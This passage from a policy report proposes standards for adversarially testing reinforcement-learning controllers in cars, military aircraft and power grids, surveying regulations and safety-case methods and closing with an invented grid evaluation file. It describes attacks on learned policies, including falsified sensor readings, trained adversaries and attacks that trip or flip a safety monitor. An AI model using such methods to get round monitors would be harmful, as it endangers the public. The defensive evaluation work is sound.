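US federal safety standards do not yet test how an automated car drives. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. In *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, Stillman reports that the agency now wants to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with tests to measure them. Evaluators have no draft standard to follow yet. NHTSA plans to seek public and industry comments first, and to finish before President Trump's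 term ends.

The background to the plan includes real failures by Waymo's cars. Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended motorway driving after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Tests of specific competencies should help with problems like these, because testers can put a construction zone or a school bus on a test track and see what the car does.

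They are less suited to finding adversarial weaknesses. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, told Stillman that a manufacturer should be able to know "with certainty" whether its vehicle meets the requirements. This favours a fixed list of published tests, which an adaptive attack does not fit because the evaluator cannot specify its final form in advance. A developer could also train a policy to pass every published test, and the policy might still fail in a slightly different situation, much as the defended Go programs lost to new variations of an attack they had learned to stop. NHTSA could in principle standardise the attack procedure instead of the scenarios, but it has not announced any plan to do so.

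### Defence

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so defence ministries set their own rules. The most relevant is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, reissued in January 2023, which requires realistic testing to show that a weapon works as expected against adaptive adversaries who take realistic countermeasures. An opponent trained to beat a frozen policy fits this description well, as does an attacker who falsifies the policy's sensor readings in a way that an enemy could. The directive binds the department and covers any autonomous weapon, however its software was trained. It does not specify how hard testers must search for failures or what failure rate is acceptable.

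The UK Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It implements the ministry's earlier principle that AI-enabled systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. The directive applies to the ministry's own teams and, through contracts, to its suppliers. It covers processes and responsibilities, so each project still has to decide which attacks to test against to demonstrate robustness.

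*Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a RAND Europe study commissioned by the British foreign office, examines how attacks on military AI could affect the risk of escalation between states. RAND argues that researchers largely assume military AI systems work, and that governance proposals rarely address what happens when an adversary disrupts or manipulates those systems. The study advises governments on how to make attacks less likely and less harmful, but it does not create a testing duty for developers.

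### What the X-62A flights had to show

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight software. Between December 2022 and September 2023, AI agents flew it on 21 test flights for an earlier DARPA programme called Air Combat Evolution. At least some of the agents were trained with reinforcement learning. The flights led to the first practice dogfight between an AI-controlled jet and an F-16 with a human pilot, in which the aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other.

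The safety argument relied mainly on limiting what the agents could do. The agents trained in simulation first, and the team introduced the manoeuvres in stages, from defensive flying to attacks and finally to head-on encounters. Safety pilots on board could switch the agents off, but DARPA reported that they did not have to during the dogfights. The agents also had to follow the same training rules as human pilots in practice combat, such as keeping a minimum distance between aircraft. When the team found problems, it changed the software and flew again. Over the programme, it changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code.

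This evidence was appropriate for a supervised experiment. Because a pilot was ready to take over, the team had to show that a failure would be recoverable, not that the policy had no exploitable weakness. The pilot in the other F-16 was a skilled opponent, but he could not train for millions of simulated time steps against a frozen copy of the agent, as Gleave and colleagues' adversaries did against their victims. DARPA did not publish the results of the dogfights, so outsiders cannot use them to judge how well the agents fought.

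The frequent software changes are normal in a research programme, but an evaluator cannot treat 21 flights as 21 tests of one policy if the policy or the software around it changed between them.

The evidence would not be sufficient if the pilot left the cockpit. Practice dogfights are already becoming routine, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, and the next step is combat beyond visual range. At that range, an agent depends on radar and data links to locate its opponent, which gives an enemy more opportunity to falsify the agent's observations.

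### Coverage and gaps

None of the instruments in the table sets a threshold for performance under attack or prescribes an adversarial search. "Included" means that an instrument's wording is broad enough to cover policies trained by reinforcement learning, even if it contains no specific guidance on them.

| Instrument | Status in October 2026 | Position on attackers | Reinforcement learning | Main gap |
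|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law; applies to providers from December 2027 or August 2028 | Requires measures against adversarial examples and poisoning where appropriate | Included | How much testing is enough |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Law; applies to manufacturers from January 2027 | Control systems must withstand foreseeable malicious attempts | Included | AI requirements still to be added |
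| European AI standards | Mostly drafts; voluntary | Separate cybersecurity draft | No dedicated standard | Final robustness and cybersecurity texts |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Parts 1 and 2 published; voluntary | Methods for assessing and proving robustness | Included if the policy is a neural network | Which property to prove |
| NIST taxonomy | Published; voluntary | Classifies attacks | Mentioned briefly | Opponents and attacks over many steps |
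| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Robustness is part of assurance | Not yet | Reinforcement learning rules |
| EASA concept paper, issue 3 | Consultation draft | Robustness is part of assurance | Yes | Legal force |
| SAE and EUROCAE ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft; voluntary | Separate security report planned | Gap report due June 2027 | A method for learned controllers |
| UN Regulation No. 155 | Law where adopted; binds vehicle manufacturers | Requires cyber risk assessment and testing | Included | Attacks through legal driving |
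| ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 | Published; voluntary | Developer chooses the evidence | Included | Minimum adversarial evidence |
| NHTSA competency tests | Plan | Not announced | Would apply to the vehicle's behaviour | A draft standard |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Binds the defence department | Requires testing against adaptive adversaries | Included | Search effort and acceptable failure rate |
| UK JSP 936 | Binds the defence ministry | Requires robust and secure systems | Included | Choice of attacks |

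## What a deployment standard would have to specify

Existing rules let whoever runs the test decide how hard to search for attacks and how badly a policy may do under the worst one found. The closest thing to a complete procedure is a family of methods from the University of York for building a safety case around a system that learns, but these methods deal mostly with accidents. A standard for adversarial evaluation could borrow much of their structure, but it would also need rules that are so far only inferences from the attack experiments.

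*The Safety of Autonomy*, by McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, similarly argues that existing safety processes still work for autonomous systems but need extra methods where a learned component makes the decisions.

### What safety-case methods cover

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) splits safety assurance into six stages: defining what the component must do for the whole system to be safe, turning this into measurable requirements, managing the training data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage the developer produces evidence and the part of the safety argument that depends on it. The requirements must cover robustness, which here means performing well on inputs that resemble the training data but don't match it, such as images of flooded roads. Security counts as a safety requirement only where it affects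 how dangerous the component's output could be.

AMLAS assumes supervised learning, in which developers divide a fixed set of examples into training and test data. A reinforcement learning policy generates its own data, so *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) replaces the data sets with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers do not see. The paper demonstrates the adapted method, AMLAS-RL, on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and stay out of eight unsafe zones.

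| | Requirement | Developers' 1,000 random trials | Verifiers' 500 random trials | Verifiers' 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle met all the requirements in random trials but missed two of them when it started 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the planning stage. Moving the starting position is a very mild adversarial test, and the example doesn't include any attacks on the policy's inputs.

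The example also shows how much the wording of a threshold matters. The written requirement is that the vehicle will not spend longer than 20 steps in unsafe zones, but the test compares the average with 20. Many missions could far exceed the limit even with an average of 15.51. The 60.8% success rate is also too close to 60% to establish that the true rate is at least 60%. With 500 trials, the verifiers would need about 63.6% to be 95% confident of that. Success in 57.6% of 250 trials does not establish that the true rate is below 60% either.

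*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole autonomous system until it enters service. It assumes that someone else has already defined "sufficiently safe" and lists the lack of accepted testing standards among the difficulties. A developer can therefore follow SACE carefully and still need another source for the threshold a system must meet.

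Security engineers use the same form of argument about attacks and call it a security assurance case. These cases are less mature. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) reports a notable lack of quality checks for them in the literature it reviewed.

The table separates what the safety-case guidance already contains from what the attack research suggests adding.

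| Requirement | In the guidance | Inferred from attack research |
|---|---|---|
| Threat statement | Hazard analysis (Imrie and colleagues) | Extending the analysis to deliberate attackers |
| Search for attacks | A justified set of tests (Hawkins and colleagues) | Tuning to the exact policy and a minimum effort |
| Thresholds | Fixed before training (Imrie and colleagues) | Applying them to the strongest attackers |
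| Clean performance | An acceptable overall level (AMLAS) | None |
| Disclosure | A log of tests and their settings (AMLAS) | Reporting the whole search space and every failed attack |
| Independence | A separate verification team (AMLAS) | Private attackers |
| Retesting | Repeating the process at each update (AMLAS) | Training new attackers each time |
| Monitoring and fallback | Both (AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues) | Attacking the monitor as well as the policy |

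### A threat statement that starts from the hazards

Imrie and colleagues got their 20-step limit from a HAZOP, a structured review in which engineers go through each part of a system and ask what would happen if a quantity were too high, too low, late or missing. The same review can produce a threat statement. For the shuttle, the hazard is a collision, one cause is a gap reading that is too high, and the engineers list who could raise the reading and by how much. This ties the attack budget to something physical, such as the tolerance at which the equipment rejects a reading. Without that link, a vendor can choose a budget small enough to pass.

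The review mostly takes staff time, because it needs people who know the machinery, the network and the policy. A more serious difficulty is that reviewers can list only the hazards they can imagine. Nobody reviewing the simulated runner would have listed an opponent who lies on the floor. The evaluator should therefore run part of the search, perhaps a fifth, under looser limits than the threat statement allows. Engineers would have to decide whether each failure found this way is possible in practice before it counted against the policy. AMLAS already requires developers to feed newly discovered failure modes back into the system's hazard analysis.

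### Minimum search effort

Andam and colleagues found that the attack settings that were strongest against one defence were often weak against another, which is a reason to tune attacks to the exact policy being evaluated. A standard could require, for instance, at least three kinds of learned attack and 200 settings drawn at random from ranges fixed in advance. Drawing 200 settings gives a 95% chance of including at least one of the strongest 1.5% in those ranges.

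A search with 200 attackers is practical for small simulators. Andam and colleagues' experiments took about 0.6 CPU-hours per attacker, so 200 attackers would take about 120 CPU-hours. If a power grid simulator ran 100 times more slowly, the same search would take about eight days on a 64-core machine. With early stopping, only policies that are about to pass would need the full search.

However, an evaluator can easily meet a minimum number of attackers by using bad ones. To guard against this, the evaluator should run the same search on an ordinary, undefended policy for the same task. If the search cannot break that policy either, the evaluator should have to explain why before using the result. A bug is the more likely explanation, though the task may just be hard to attack.

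Fixed lists of attacks also go out of date, as KataGo's original adversary did. The standard should therefore specify a procedure for training attackers, and a committee should review the permitted attack methods and ranges regularly, say once a year. Regulators like fixed tests because manufacturers can know the result beforehand, which they cannot do with this procedure. But a manufacturer can run the procedure itself with its own random seeds and aim to pass with a margin.

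### Thresholds and useful policies

An evaluator who has already seen the results can usually find a score on which the policy passes, so the standard should require the operator to set four values before testing begins: the lowest acceptable return across the strongest attackers, the highest acceptable rate of safety violations, the fraction of attackers that counts as the tail, and the lowest acceptable clean return. The operator should also state that return thresholds apply to the lower bound of a confidence interval and the violation threshold to the upper bound, so that running fewer episodes never makes it easier for a policy to pass.

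Safety violations need their own threshold because an attack can increase both violations and return. The floor on clean return rules out policies that are safe only because they do nothing, such as a shuttle that never leaves the depot. AMLAS makes the same point about components that are safe but not fit for purpose. Checking the floor takes little extra work. The floor will exclude some robust policies, since robust training often lowers clean return, so the operator should base it on what the service needs rather than on the best score any policy has achieved.

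The hardest objection to answer is that strict limits on the worst case keep useful policies out of service. New Lines Institute (2026), a US think tank, argues that the difficulty of using machine learning in safety-critical applications already sharply limits its benefits. Suppose a braking policy would prevent 20 crashes a year across a fleet, and attackers would use it to cause three. The policy might fail a threshold based only on attacked journeys, and the fleet would then have 17 more crashes a year than if the policy were deployed.

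A threshold should therefore take into account what the policy replaces and how often an attacker is likely to have an opportunity. But the figure of three crashes is much less reliable than the figure of 20. Attacks may become more common once people know they work, and every vehicle in the fleet runs the same weights, so an attack that works on one probably works on all. An operator that can quickly switch the policy off across the fleet can reasonably accept some risk of attack in return for safer ordinary driving. The objection is much weaker if the operator can't do this.

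### Disclosing the search without publishing the attacks

The report should list every kind of attack, the range of each setting, the number of attackers and seeds, the episodes per attacker and all returns, including those from attackers that failed. Without these details, "no attack succeeded" could describe 30 attackers or 3,000. The report should also describe the simulator. CNAS (2024), a US defence think tank, recommends that military test plans specify when testers will use simulation and how they will validate it, especially for systems that adversaries are likely to deceive. Recording this information takes little effort if the software saves its settings.

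Publishing such a report could show attackers where to look. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* argues that cryptographers settled this question long ago. The algorithms that protect US federal systems are public, and NIST chose its newest ones through an open process, which is why people trust them.

The comparison with cryptography works for methods, but less well for results. Cryptographers publish the algorithm and keep the key secret, and a working attack on one deployed policy is closer to a key. Kellin Pelrine learned to beat KataGo by studying the adversary's games, so publishing those records helped people use the attack. A sensible rule is to publish the procedure and the scores, but send the working attacks only to the vendor, the operator and anyone else running the same policy. The evaluator can release the attacks after a fix, although the Go results suggest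 that a fix may not last.

The evaluator keeps some attackers private so that vendors cannot train against them. It needs to replace these attackers after each use, because a vendor who fails and resubmits has learned something about them.

### Independent evaluators

Developers write a safety case to show that their system is safe, and they may not look hard for evidence that it is not. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias among the standing criticisms of safety cases. In attack research, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 defences whose designers had tried to test them properly.

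Outsiders also catch simple mistakes. As printed, Imrie and colleagues' formulas for reaching the goal and for colliding have their labels swapped. Their results make sense only with the correct labels, so the error is probably only in the text. If a real proof contained the same error, a vehicle that crashed in at least 60% of its missions would pass.

An independent evaluator needs the weights, the simulator and the code around the policy, which vendors may be reluctant to hand over. The evaluator will also know the system less well than its developers do, so its attacks may be weaker than theirs. The vendor should therefore have to supply its own strongest attacks as a starting point. The operator or regulator should choose the evaluator, since an evaluator who depends on vendors for work has a reason to be lenient.

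Organisations that could assess policies against a deployment standard may already exist. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal for the US Defense Department to designate federally funded research centres, including one at MITRE, as third-party assessors. The proposal concerns standards for evaluating frontier AI models, but MITRE is also where Bissey and colleagues developed their tests of learned policies.

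### Retesting after every retraining

Under AMLAS, developers repeat the deployment process whenever they update the component. For a learned policy, an update should include any change to the weights, however small, and any change to the sensors, the filters in front of the policy or the place where it operates. After Gross and colleagues retrained a taxi policy to fix one weak reading, all the other readings became weak.

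The risk of deploying a serious weakness also grows with each new version. If each monthly version independently has a 5% chance of a serious weakness, the chance that at least one version deployed in a year has one is 46%.

Full retesting every month would be expensive and could delay an urgent repair. Testing in stages would help. The evaluator would first run the old attackers, which takes hours, then continue training the strongest of them against the new policy, and finally train new attackers from scratch. An operator could release an urgent repair after the first stage if the fallback controller stayed connected and the remaining stages had a deadline. Skipping the later stages altogether would repeat the mistake of judging KataGo by its old adversary.

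### Monitoring and a fallback controller

No search finds every attack, so the system needs a way to limit the damage from attacks the search missed. AMLAS requires developers to monitor the component's outputs, its internal states and the assumptions behind its safety case, and to log erroneous inputs, including those caused by adversaries. SACE adds a *minimum risk strategy*, a plan for what the system does when it leaves the conditions it was built for. A satellite, for example, can turn its solar panels to the sun and wait for commands. Imrie and colleagues suggest overriding the policy's action with a predefined safe one.

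Handing control to a person is often too slow. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to steer an automated car steadily after taking over. A shuttle 12 metres behind a truck and closing at 2 metres per second will hit the truck in six seconds, so its fallback has to be automatic braking.

A monitor also gives the attacker a new target. An attacker can trigger alarms to stop the service, and may also be able to make control switch back and forth. Hawkins and colleagues discuss rapid switching as a problem at the edge of a system's operating conditions, and suggest treating the system as outside those conditions for a minimum period, which would also help against an attacker.

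The monitor should use at least one source of information that the attacker in the threat statement cannot reach. It should not rely on the policy's own confidence, which gave almost no warning of KataGo's losses. The evaluator should train attackers against the policy and monitor together. Each activation should go into a log that someone reads. The main drawbacks are the need for an extra sensor and the time during normal operation when a false alarm leaves the less capable controller in charge.

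### An invented evaluation file

The following file, including its numbers, is invented. The policy it describes adjusts the output of 12 power stations every five minutes to keep 40 transmission lines within their limits. The policy's return is the money it saves per day compared with the existing rule-based controller, excluding the cost of any blackout.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A blackout affecting more than 50 megawatts of demand |
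| What the attacker may change | Load readings from six lines whose sensors share a radio link |
| Size | At most 3% of a line's capacity, because the network rejects readings further than that from a backup meter |
| Timing | Up to two hours in any day |
| Knowledge | The policy's weights and the alarm settings, but not future demand |
| Search | 200 new attackers for each version tested, using SA-RL, PA-AD and Robust SARSA |
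| Tail | The worst 1% of attackers on each measure, or two out of 200 |
| Confirmation | The ten strongest attackers run again on 2,000 new simulated days each |
| Assumption | The supplier did not tamper with training |

The operator expects an attacker to get into the radio link on about one day every five years. It will accept a blackout on 2% of attacked days, or about one blackout every 250 years.

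The policy alone failed, so the evaluator tested it again with an alarm and a fallback. The alarm compares the six readings with values calculated from the other 34 lines. If they disagree by more than 2% for 15 minutes, the old controller takes over for the rest of the day.

| Measure | Threshold | Policy alone | With alarm and fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving per day, no attack | At least €40,000 | €52,000 | €46,000 |
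| Saving per attacked day, tail | At least €0 | €11,000 | €9,000 |
| Attacked days with a blackout, tail | At most 2% | 7.0% | 1.2% |

The policy's 1.2% blackout rate comes from 48 blackouts in 4,000 simulated days. The upper end of its 95% confidence interval is about 1.6%, so it meets the threshold. The evaluator gives a conditional pass. The operator may use the policy only with the fallback connected, and must report every alarm and have the system retested after any change to the weights or the alarm. A more sensitive alarm would have prevented more blackouts, but its false alarms would have cut the saving on normal days to €33,000, below the floor.

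The decision depends heavily on two entries in the file. The table shows the same policy's tail blackout rate under different choices. The policy meets both saving thresholds in every row.

| Limit on a false reading | Tail fraction | Policy alone | With alarm and fallback | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.4% | Not needed | Pass |
| 3% | 5% | 1.6% | Not needed | Pass |
| 3% | 1% | 7.0% | 1.2% | Conditional pass |
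| 5% | 1% | 19% | 6.5% | Refusal |

With a tail of 5%, the score is the average over ten attackers. The two strongest cause blackouts on 9% and 5% of attacked days, and the other eight average 0.25%, so the score is 1.6%. The policy then passes without a fallback, even though anyone who found the strongest attack could cause a blackout on 9% of attacked days. The smaller tail is the better choice because the threat is a deliberate attacker.

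The right budget depends on the equipment. The 3% limit holds only if the backup meters are accurate. If they have drifted by 2%, the attacker can falsify a reading by up to 5%, which can overload a line before the 15 minutes are up. In that case, the correct decision is to refuse deployment. The operator would probably learn more from having an engineer check the six meters than from training another thousand attackers.
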